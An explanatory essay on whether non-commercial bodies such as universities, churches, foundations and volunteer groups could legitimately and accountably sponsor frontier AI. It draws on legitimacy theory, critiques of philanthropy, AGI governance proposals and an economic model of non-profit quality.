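# Non-profit, academic and religious sponsorship of advanced AI: legitimacy, accountability and security

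## Who the sponsors are and what sponsoring advanced AI involves

Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or near the leading edge of capability, up to systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Each has a sponsor, the body that funds the project and makes the final decisions about its purpose, leaders and release. Nearly all sponsors today are companies, but a non-commercial body could also be one. Non-commercial bodies are not run for their owners' profit, and include charities, foundations, universities, churches and volunteer associations. They have a long history in AI research. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, philanthropists gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the field, largely through university laboratories, before corporate and venture funding grew far larger.

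If a consortium of universities, a foundation or a church announced that it would build a frontier model, outsiders would need to know whether it could do so before accepting the project. They would also need to know whether it would keep to its purpose under pressure from money, staff and rivals (gradual departure from a founding purpose is known as mission drift), and whether people outside it would have reason to accept its decisions. A good answer to one of these questions is not evidence about the others. For example, a foundation with a vast endowment might build a superb model that nobody had authorised it to build, and a church might have its members' trust but no engineers.

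Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask anyone who builds or funds frontier AI more pointed questions. Who inside the organisation can stop the work, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They had the big laboratories in mind, but they want funds and research institutes to answer publicly too. A charity's good intentions would not be an adequate answer to the first question.

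### How developers make a frontier model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets these numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, divides the work into stages.

First, developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out harmful content, sometimes including dangerous technical knowledge. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and requires more computing power, or compute, than any other stage. Developers may own or rent their compute. The resulting base model has broad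 knowledge but is still unrefined.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less compute but a great deal of human labour. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, though tests before release often overstate how well a system performs in real work. Engineers then add filters, web access and other software around the model, release the finished system to users, and continue to monitor and update it.

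Gathering the data, people and compute to build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Four decisions in the sponsor's hands

The sponsor first decides what to train, and some non-commercial sponsors are not trying to match the companies' models. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is working on "Scientist AI", a system that would reason about the world and estimate probabilities without acting on its own. In 2025 it had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In June 2026 the British public research funder UKRI backed two laboratories, led by University College London and the University of Oxford, with £60 million. One will build open-source AI for widely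 available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast centralised computing power, according to WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*. These sponsors may have picked the same projects even with unlimited money, but budgets this size could hardly have paid for a conventional frontier model.

Sponsors can lose the staff they hire to rivals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that EleutherAI, a research group started by volunteers, has lost people to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where their pay tripled or quadrupled. A sponsor that cannot match such offers may end up training staff for its competitors.

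Sponsoring advanced AI also involves deciding when to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are usually held separately, with no link between them. They would accept a developer's account of its controls only if it included a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested. They would prefer an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. Their model is the rocket launch, where a controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

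That standard would be awkward for a university consortium. If a dozen universities share a project, it is unclear whether one rector's refusal would halt it or whether a majority would be needed. A charity has no shareholders to press it to continue, but it might still lose its place at the frontier if it paused while others carried on. The heads of the largest laboratories complained of the same problem in September 2026, when they said that none of them could slow down alone.

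The sponsor's last decision is who gets access to the model. It can keep the weights and offer the model through a website or programming interface, which it can later shut off. Or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Theft of the weights would take this choice away from the sponsor, which is why RAND, a research organisation, grades developers' protection of their weights from SL1 to SL5. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has recruited a prominent board partly because of this concern. Such a board offers some protection, but outsiders would also want to know who can remove its members.

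### Who appoints, who pays and who can object

American tax law classifies charities as either private foundations or public charities. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* describes a private foundation as typically controlled by a family or small group and funded by a few large gifts and investment income. A public charity gets more of its support from the public or government and interacts with them more. Because private foundations are less open to public scrutiny, the law restricts their operations and taxes them if they break the restrictions. Cullinane Law's *Difference Between Public Charity and Private Foundation* explains that churches and universities count as public charities regardless of where their funds come from.

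That grouping is too coarse for judging an AI sponsor, because a bishop and a university council answer to very different people. The table separates them and describes the usual pattern, though individual bodies depart from it.

| Type of sponsor | Who appoints the leaders | Where the money comes from | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A founding family, or a small board that picks its own successors | One or a few donors, and investment income | Tax authorities and charity regulators; hardly anyone else |
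| Public charity | A board, which often picks its own successors | Many donors, government grants, fees | Regulators, and donors who can stop giving |
| University | A governing council or trustees; in some public universities, the state | Government, tuition fees, research grants, endowment | Staff, students, research funders, legislators |
| Religious body | A hierarchy or a congregation, depending on the tradition | Members' gifts, property, investments | Members and higher religious authorities |
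| Volunteer association | Founders and the most active contributors; sometimes an election | Donated time, grants, borrowed compute | Contributors, who can leave, and whoever lends the compute |
| Non-profit that controls a company | The non-profit's board, which also chooses the company's directors | The company's investors and customers | Charity regulators on one side, investors on the other |

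The right to object achieves little unless the sponsor is also accountable, meaning that it must explain its decisions to someone who can examine them and impose consequences. A student may protest against a university's model but can't cut the university's budget, as a legislature can.

Real projects can also span more than one row of the table. According to the IRS, most private foundations make grants rather than run their own programmes, so a foundation is more likely to pay for a model than to build one. Current AI, a non-profit that wants to create a free public alternative to companies' models, started with €100 million from the French government. The Ford and MacArthur foundations also contributed, as did two companies, DeepMind and Salesforce, and commitments now exceed $400 million. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, said of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders" (Stanciuc,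 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). None of them expects a financial return, but any of them can decline to renew its funding, and the two companies sell AI themselves.

Volunteers also depend on others. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations joined the BigScience Workshop to build a language model called BLOOM. A company, Hugging Face, coordinated them, and the French government subsidised their time on a national supercomputer, according to Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. The supercomputer is a good place to start when working out who held power in that project. Outside resources are also a good place to start with Biohub, a non-profit that Mark Zuckerberg backs. The US government, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have joined it in a $1.8 billion effort to gather open biological data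 for training AI, according to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*.

### What the law ties down

The non-distribution constraint is the rule that most clearly separates a non-profit from a company. A non-profit may charge for its services and earn a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. This removes one motive for cutting corners, but it does not stop a non-profit from paying competitive salaries or wanting to be first.

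It also closes off a source of money, because a body that can never pay dividends has no shares to sell. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*, OpenAI could not raise the billions it needed as a non-profit and now operates through a public benefit corporation under a non-profit parent. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public benefit against the shareholders' interests. Unlike a charity, it can distribute profits to its owners.

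Many scholars of business law doubt that managers stay diligent without shareholders watching them. Hwang and Lund (2025) studied non-profit enterprise and found lasting economic success where those scholars would expect waste. This finding counters the claim that non-profits must be badly run, but it does not show whether a prosperous non-profit stays faithful to its purpose, which is probably the more important question for AI.

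The second legal tie, the charitable purpose, concerns fidelity. It is the stated public aim to which the law binds a charity's assets. American tax law accepts religious, educational and scientific purposes and testing for public safety, among others. Building AI is not a listed purpose, so a sponsor would have to present its model as a means to one that is. How tightly the purpose binds depends on its wording. The OpenAI Foundation gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its directors could defend a very wide range of decisions under that wording, including opposite ones. A regulator could hold directors far more closely to a purpose such as "to publish language models for the study of endangered languages".

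### Having the right and seeming to have it

A sponsor can obey all these laws and still face the complaint that nobody gave it the right to decide. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy that people tend to confuse in such arguments. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule. It is legitimate in the sociological sense, or has perceived legitimacy, if people widely believe that it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but only argument can settle whether the institution has the right to rule.

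An institution has no basis for claiming authority unless it has the right to govern, and it will struggle to win support from democratic publics unless they believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish legitimacy from self-interest, since people can gain from an institution that has no right to govern them. A church that gave its model away would benefit its users, but that would not entitle it to decide what the model may do to everybody else. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution can deserve support without being fully just.

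They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules to states and depend on states' consent. An AI developer issues no such rules, so the idea applies only in a looser form, as a justified claim to make decisions that bind or seriously affect other people.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several systems of AI governance, rates the frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised them, and on accountability, because the laboratories report on themselves. A private foundation that built a frontier model on its own authority would fail on both for the same reasons.

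### Belfield's seven properties

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offers the most usable checklist for comparing sponsors, though it leaves out non-commercial ones. It lists seven properties that a project to build advanced AI should have and ranks three kinds of project on each: a private one, a national one, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. In the table, 1 is best and 3 is worst.

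| Property | What it requires | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People can and do accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Staff, buildings and computers keep the system from those who would misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | No deployment until rigorous tests show the system is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No race that tempts developers into shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
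| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those who run the AI are unlikely to turn it against others' rights or against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to an open debate. They show the order of the options but not how far apart they are, so adding them up would be meaningless. The allied project ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. His definition of "legitimate" combines the two senses by requiring both that people can accept the process and that they do accept it. A much-loved university might meet the second condition but not the first.

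Belfield omits academic and open-source projects only because he thinks none could raise enough money. He expects the computing cluster for a frontier model to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if trends continue. He says his case would be weaker if extra compute stopped producing better models, better algorithms reduced the need for it, or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Oxford, UCL and their partners are in effect betting on better algorithms and distributed training.

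His exclusion therefore concerns only feasibility, not the other six properties. His reasons for marking companies down suggest roughly how a charity would score on those six. He objects that a private actor would be making decisions for all of humanity, which applies equally to a foundation or a church. He also objects that companies offer little guarantee of sharing the benefits, but a charitable purpose and the non-distribution constraint help with this.

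A university might well do worse than a company on security. Belfield expects that protection against hostile states would require intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a rule that staff get permission to attend conferences abroad, and he thinks these conditions would drive staff away even from AI companies. He blames racing on market competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves. A charity has no shareholders, but its cash is also finite, and it would hire from the same small pool of engineers as the companies it hoped to improve on.

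## Arguments about who has the right to build advanced AI

Political theorists devised most of their tests of legitimacy for governments and for bodies such as the European Union. The tests also help in judging when other people have good reason to accept an AI sponsor's decisions.

### Participation, process and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to sort arguments for legitimacy into two kinds. Under input legitimacy, or government "by the people", decisions should respond to what the governed want. Under output legitimacy, or government "for the people", decisions should solve problems that people cannot solve alone, and courts and other safeguards should keep rulers from abusing their power. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) holds that success on one side cannot fully make up for failure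 on the other. A foundation that promises to cure diseases with its model is making an output argument, but even if it keeps the promise, patients will have had no say in what else the model can do.

Scharpf argues that a policy that interferes with life, liberty or property needs a much stronger defence than one that leaves people better off and threatens nothing they care about. He thinks this explains why Europeans took the legitimacy of European institutions for granted during the decades when those institutions dealt mostly with trade and product standards.

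Consent also has limits, because a group can only consent for itself. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that unions, clubs and organisations such as Greenpeace may govern themselves democratically, but their power over members depends on voluntary compliance or the state's backing. Even a democratic state has no mandate from foreigners. Germany's central bank could put French people out of work when it set interest rates, though they had never authorised it to do so. By the same reasoning, a church whose members all voted for an AI project would have a mandate only from those members.

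Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds the process between participation and results as a further standard for legitimacy. She calls it throughput, or government "with the people", and judges it by whether decision-making is competent, accountable, transparent and open to outside groups. She thinks strong results can partly offset weak participation, and vice versa, but a good process cannot make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or biased process, however, can discredit both. On this view, a university consortium could not use committees and consultations as a substitute for a mandate to build advanced AI.

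### A standard for institutions without voters

No electorate includes everyone a frontier model might affect. Buchanan and Keohane faced the same difficulty with global institutions, and they reject the simplest solutions. The consent of states is not enough, they argue, because a government that abuses its citizens has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is not enough either, because weak ones are often in no position to refuse and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. A worldwide vote would need a global public and global institutions that do not exist.

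Under one proposed set of conditions, an institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and is presumed illegitimate without it. An AI sponsor might come closest to meeting this condition with a licence or statute that parliaments could withdraw. A tax exemption would hardly count, because it doesn't show whether legislators want the organisation to build a powerful AI.

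The institution must also be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security, basic liberty and subsistence. The bar is deliberately low because people disagree about what more justice requires.

The next consideration is comparative benefit. People have reason to support an institution because it provides something they could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. A charity would therefore have to show that its model was useful and that the charity itself compared well with the companies and governments that could build one instead.

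Under Buchanan and Keohane's next condition, integrity, an institution loses its claim if its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures and goals. Their example is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN officials did not follow the organisation's own accountability rules. Severe mission drift would be a failure of integrity for a non-commercial sponsor, so a sponsor that abandons its purpose may also lose whatever right it had to decide.

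Outsiders can rarely check all this for themselves. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require an institution to publish usable information, justify its most consequential policies and let critics challenge even the terms of its accountability. If it persistently refuses, they presume the worst, as a buyer would if a used-car dealer refused to let a mechanic inspect the car. Accountability to the wrong people does not solve this problem. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donor countries. A foundation that reports faithfully to its founder has the same defect.

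They weigh moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity together, so an institution might fall short on one or two and still deserve support if the alternatives were bad enough and it had the means and will to improve. Any AI developer could claim this exception by describing its rivals as reckless.

### What a charity can offer that a company cannot

A non-commercial sponsor has no shareholders, so it could spend two years testing a model when a company's investors would be asking for revenue. It may also plan further ahead, since American foundations are perpetual by default. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and well-known critic of philanthropy, accepts part of this case. He argues that foundations can pay for slow, risky experiments because neither shareholders nor voters can punish them for failing.

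Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that most beings whose interests matter may not yet exist, and that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them. A charity with a long horizon might help by making future people its beneficiaries. However, those people could never correct the charity if it misjudged their interests, so this argument supports including such charities in the debate but does little to justify letting one settle it.

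A charity's purpose also supports its claim to build advanced AI, because a regulator can hold the charity to it. But a public purpose does not sharply distinguish charities from companies, since some companies also claim to act for everyone. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays, one by the head of OpenAI and one by the head of Anthropic, about the future that AI could bring. Despite their different styles, both essays present the author's company as indispensable to humanity's future and say little about it as a business. The poor and the sick appear as beneficiaries, with no part in choosing that future. Two essays are thin evidence about an industry, and a close reading cannot show whether the public believed them.

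These advantages give outsiders some reason to expect a sponsor to make good decisions, but they do not explain why the sponsor should be the one to make them.

### The critics of philanthropic power

Reich develops this objection in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Customers can drive a company out of business and voters can remove a politician, but a foundation has neither. The people who know its work best are usually hoping for another grant, so they have reason not to criticize it. Reich calls big philanthropy an exercise of power and thinks it needs to be justified like any other.

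For most of the 19th century, nobody in the United States could set up a grant-making foundation without permission from a democratic body. John D. Rockefeller met widespread criticism when he sought a federal charter for his, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis later told an inquiry into industrial relations that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". Founders no longer need such permission, and taxpayers now subsidize their donations. In 2017 a donor in the top tax bracket could give $1,000 to charity at a personal cost of $610, because the government gave up the other $390 in tax. A philanthropist who justifies funding an AI project by saying "it's my money" may therefore be only partly right.

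Reich's critics think he overstates foundations' lack of accountability. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* calls the charge too formalistic and compares foundations with federal judges, who never face voters but still respond to public opinion. The point is fair for foundations that care about their reputations, but someone has to apply that informal pressure. Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* reports that the New York Times and the Financial Times had both given up their dedicated philanthropy reporters while the largest foundations grew. An AI laboratory would be even harder for outsiders to watch because of its secrets and the technical detail of its work.

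The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings objects in the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022) that donors influence outcomes the people ought to control. She also objects that donors are paternalistic, because they expect the people they help to defer to the donors' view of what is good for them. The objection to paternalism can apply even when a donor does only good.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrate this with the Gates Foundation's HIV/AIDS programme in Botswana, which began in 2000. By 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but child and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care, though the timing alone cannot prove it. They also complained that the foundation had excluded elected officials from its decisions. Saunders-Hastings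 and Reich think the foundation's work has probably done far more good than harm, but they still ask why the people of Botswana had so little say in it.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich draw on the all-affected principle, the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. Taken literally, the principle is absurd, because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, it would give every hopeful suitor a say in whom a woman marries. Theorists usually avoid this problem by applying the principle only to political institutions, which can then regulate everyone else on the public's behalf. Saunders-Hastings and Reich reply that where those institutions are missing or unjust, some of the duty to include people passes to private actors. No global institution gives everyone a say over AI, so by this argument some of that duty would fall on a sponsor of advanced AI.

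They also think philanthropists owe people a voice for a reason that applies less to companies. Companies affect others while pursuing their own interests, but philanthropists claim to act for the people they affect, and it is especially disrespectful to exclude people from decisions made in their name. On this view, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity gives all of humanity a grievance if it decides alone. They accept that companies probably cause more harm.

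Saunders-Hastings, according to Boesch's review of her book, accepts undemocratic philanthropy in some cases as a "countervailing force" against stronger undemocratic influences. An AI charity could claim that role if it published safety research or open tools that made users less dependent on a few companies. The argument would no longer apply if the charity overtook those companies, because it would then be the stronger influence.

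### A sponsor with a creed

Religious sponsors raise a further difficulty because they may aim to spread beliefs that many users reject. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life. He held that when they use the state's power over one another on the most basic matters, they owe each other reasons that people of other faiths, or none, could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), he allowed believers to bring religious arguments into politics, provided they also offered public reasons in due course.

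Rawls did not apply this duty to the internal life of churches and universities. A church could train a model on its doctrine, label it clearly and offer it to anyone interested without breaking any of his rules, just as it can print a catechism. The same model would be much harder to defend if a government used it to decide who received benefits, or if people had no comparable system to turn to, because its doctrine would then govern people who had never accepted it.

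*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies two tests to authority over AI. First, those in charge must justify their decisions with reasons accessible to the people bound by them. Second, nobody should hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, so people need a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions. A doctrinal chatbot that users can close passes easily, but a doctrinal system that nobody can avoid or appeal against fails both tests, even if the doctrine is true.

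Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, gave a forceful religious reply to Rawls in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with Robert Audi. He argued that many believers hold, as part of their faith, that they should decide questions of justice by that faith, so asking them to set it aside burdens them in a way it does not burden secular citizens. He also doubted that any set of principles would be acceptable to all reasonable people.

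Wolterstorff's reply applies fairly well to AI. Every developer trains some values into its model, and a secular company's rules about sex, death or blasphemy can look sectarian to a devout user. A church may fairly ask why its values need a special defence when a company's do not. But the believers he defends still have to persuade their fellow citizens and accept the outcome of a fair vote, whereas a model's users get no vote on its training. His argument therefore supports letting many openly labelled models compete, but not building one creed, religious or secular, into a system that everyone must live under.

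Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. In 2004 he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that then intended to build a superhuman AI itself. One of his requirements was that the project not give people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. If the programmers gave the AI their own values, everyone with different values would have reason to seize the project, sabotage it or race to finish first. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

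Nobody knows how to calculate such a thing, and someone would still have to decide whose wishes to include and how to extrapolate them. A believer might regard the procedure itself as a secular creed. Rivals would also need proof that the programmers had followed it. These objections weaken the proposal more than the requirement. Rawls appeals to respect for other people, which a sponsor convinced that its beliefs are true might think less important than saving them. Yudkowsky gives even that sponsor a reason to hold back, which is that its rivals are just as convinced of their own beliefs.

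### MacAskill and Bostrom on private ownership

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar want governments to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, on the model of the satellite consortium Intelsat. Forethought, the research group behind that proposal, argues that a private project would be dangerous. Whoever builds AGI must decide what it will obey. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say, including wherever the AI's written principles were unclear. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain a large enough lead to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make the board a world government.

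In a company, that power might fall to the chief executive, who could outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them. Otherwise it would fall to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. The note therefore favours a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. Its argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world would multiply it only about tenfold.

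Forethought holds these views weakly, and its note contains the best reply to them. A private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government has armed force, can monitor the company and can take it over. The danger also depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and nobody knows whether it will be. If it isn't, a private developer might have no more power than a large company has now. Valuing representation by the number of people represented is also crude, since it treats leaving billions of people out of a democratic coalition as a minor loss.

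Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that government control would be more representative than private control. An American national project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of people who live outside the United States from ownership and influence. Even Americans might have little control. Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until after Franklin Roosevelt's death. Bostrom would rather have AGI developed by companies that the host government regulates and whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. Both the company and the government could then block a dangerous step, and rivals could invest in the project instead of fighting it.

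He compares the options with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. For a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else, it would be 0.96. Ownership through widely held shares is therefore slightly less unequal than ownership by all Americans, even before governments tax the profits.

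This is a modest advantage. Bostrom's proposal might spread profits far more widely than power. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He also notes that three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. His illustration includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares on those terms and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would cast about 91% of the votes.

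A deeper objection is that shareholders' claim on a company does not give the company a right to rule people who own no shares. Bostrom's defence is that those people would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives. That may well be true, and it would count in favour of shareholding under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, but it would show only that shareholding is the least bad option, not that the company has a mandate.

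Making the private body a charity would only partly address MacAskill's worry. It would remove the large shareholders and the profits they could take, but the chief executive and the board would remain, as would the problem of who interprets the AI's principles. A charitable purpose would give them something to interpret, but a board with an overwhelming technological lead might not fear the regulator who enforces that purpose. If the trustees choose their own successors, a charity could leave power with fewer people than a listed company does.

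Bostrom's argument is weakened more when the builder is a charity. A charity has no shares to sell, so it cannot offer rivals a stake or give powerful investors a reason to defend its independence. If five trustees had sole control over an AGI, the Gini coefficient for influence over it would be almost exactly 1, however generously they distributed the benefits. Bostrom suggests that charities and religious organisations could instead buy shares for people too poor to invest and let those people decide democratically how to vote. A church might then have more legitimate influence over AGI as a shareholder than as a builder.

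### Three sponsors and two projects

Three hypothetical organizations build AI. The first is a consortium of twelve universities in several democracies, funded by public grants and run by a council of rectors. The second is a global church whose hierarchy wants its model to follow the church's moral teaching. The third is a foundation whose only donor picks its five trustees. Each first builds a small language model for reading old manuscripts, then a system so capable at research and military planning that whoever controls it could overpower governments.

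None of the theorists has judged these cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their tests. In each cell, the first word is the verdict on the manuscript model and the second is the verdict on the powerful system.

| Test | University consortium | Global church | Single-donor foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people it affects consent | Pass → Fail | Pass → Fail | Pass → Fail |
| The process is open and fair | Pass → Doubtful | Doubtful → Fail | Fail → Fail |
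| It respects basic rights, beats the alternatives and keeps to its purpose | Pass → Unknown | Pass → Unknown | Pass → Unknown |
| Outsiders could accept its reasons | Pass → Doubtful | Pass → Fail | Pass → Doubtful |
| Rivals have no motive to fight over it | Pass → Fail | Pass → Fail | Pass → Fail |

The manuscript model passes the consent test because it affects hardly anyone who does not choose to use it, and scholars who dislike the church's version can use another. Nobody can opt out of a change in world power, so the second project would need a mandate from people far beyond each sponsor's members, staff or donors, which none of the three sponsors has.

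The foundation's process is equally closed in both cases. This hardly matters for the manuscript model because, as Scharpf argues, decisions that threaten nobody's important interests need little justification. It would disqualify the foundation from building the powerful system. For the church, the biggest difference between the cases is whether its reasons are acceptable. Doctrine is an acceptable basis for a tool that people choose to use, but not for a system with power over people of other faiths. The universities can give more acceptable reasons, though foreign governments might see their system as a weapon of the countries that paid for it.

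Legislation could fix some of these failures. Scharpf notes that legislators usually set the purposes and powers of independent central banks and can take their independence away. Parliaments could authorise the consortium on similar terms, and it already answers to public funders and several governments. The foundation would first have to stop letting its donor choose the trustees, and the church would have to keep its doctrine out of the system's decisions about outsiders. Even then, the authority would come only from the citizens of the countries that passed the laws.

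A sponsor without such a law could still invoke the exception for grim alternatives. If a reckless company were months from building the same system and no government would act, Buchanan and Keohane would leave room to support even a badly flawed sponsor, provided it was able and willing to correct its flaws. Outsiders would need to be able to check that the emergency was real, but if the sponsor kept its work secret, they would have to rely on its word.

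## What economic models and cost figures say about non-profit developers

### Why buyers might trust a non-profit

A sponsor that asks people to prefer it to a company needs to show that its legal form would change how it behaves. Economists have a well-known argument that it would, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out in the Yale Law Journal in 1980. Some sellers can cut quality after the customer has paid, and the customer either never notices or can't prove it, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. For example, parents can't spend all day in a nursery checking on the staff. If the nursery is a company, its owners keep whatever they save by hiring worse staff. A non-profit's managers can't keep that money, so they have less reason to cheat, and parents who understand this will trust them more.

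Some evidence supports this. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites research which found that for-profit nursing homes in America used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients quiet, than non-profit ones.

Buyers of AI face a similar problem. A hospital can try out a diagnostic system on a few hundred old cases, but it can't easily tell whether the developer spent three months or three days looking for rare failures.

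CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) criticizes Hansmann's theory, arguing that buyers now know much more than they did in his best examples, since anyone can look up a university's ranking. It also points out that most dental practices are for-profit, even though patients can hardly judge the quality of a filling. The first point is weaker for AI because pre-release tests are so unreliable.

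*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) makes a more damaging objection: managers want leisure as well as money. A non-profit's manager who skips careful work gains free time, just as a company's manager does, so the article concludes that both will cheat. It adds that buyers can't treat the non-profit form as a sign of honesty, because an inefficient cheat gives up very little by adopting it. This argument is theoretical, and the nursing homes are a counterexample of sorts, but it shows that the non-distribution constraint removes only the financial motive to cheat.

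### A founder's choice in numbers

Glaeser and Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model to explain why even a selfish founder might give up the right to profits. In the model, the founder first chooses between a company and a non-profit, then sells one unit of a product, and only afterwards decides its quality, which no court can verify. The last column below gives invented example values.

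| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | The quality the founder delivers | The founder chooses |
| t | Full quality | 5 |
| z | What buyers would pay for full quality | 30 or 40 |
| m | What buyers knock off the price for each unit of quality they expect to be missing | 6 |
| c(q) | The cash cost of quality, which rises faster and faster | q²/2 |
| b | The founder's guilt or lost reputation for each missing unit | 2 |
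| d | What a dollar of perks is worth to the founder, always less than 1 | 0.5 |

The company's founder can keep every dollar saved, so they raise quality only until the next unit costs as much as the guilt it avoids, where c′(q) = b. The non-profit's founder can spend savings only on perks such as nicer offices or shorter days. A saved dollar is worth only d to them, so they stop where d × c′(q) = b. Since d is less than 1, the non-profit's quality is higher. In the example, the company delivers a quality of 2 and the non-profit delivers 4.

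Buyers foresee this and pay the non-profit more. Write f for the company's quality and n for the non-profit's. A selfish founder chooses the non-profit if

(b + m)(n − f) − [c(n) − c(f)] > (1 − d)[z − m(t − n) − c(n)]

The left side is the founder's gain from committing to better quality, minus the cost of providing it, and the right side is the founder's loss from taking the surplus as perks instead of cash.

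| | Company, z = 30 | Non-profit, z = 30 | Company, z = 40 | Non-profit, z = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 12 | 24 | 22 | 34 |
| Cash cost | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 10 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 10 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Guilt and lost reputation | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net benefit | 4 | 6 | 14 | 11 |

If buyers would pay 30 for full quality, the left side is 10 and the right side is 8, so the founder does better with a non-profit. If they would pay 40, the right side rises to 13 and the founder prefers a company, even though the non-profit would still make the better product. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit.

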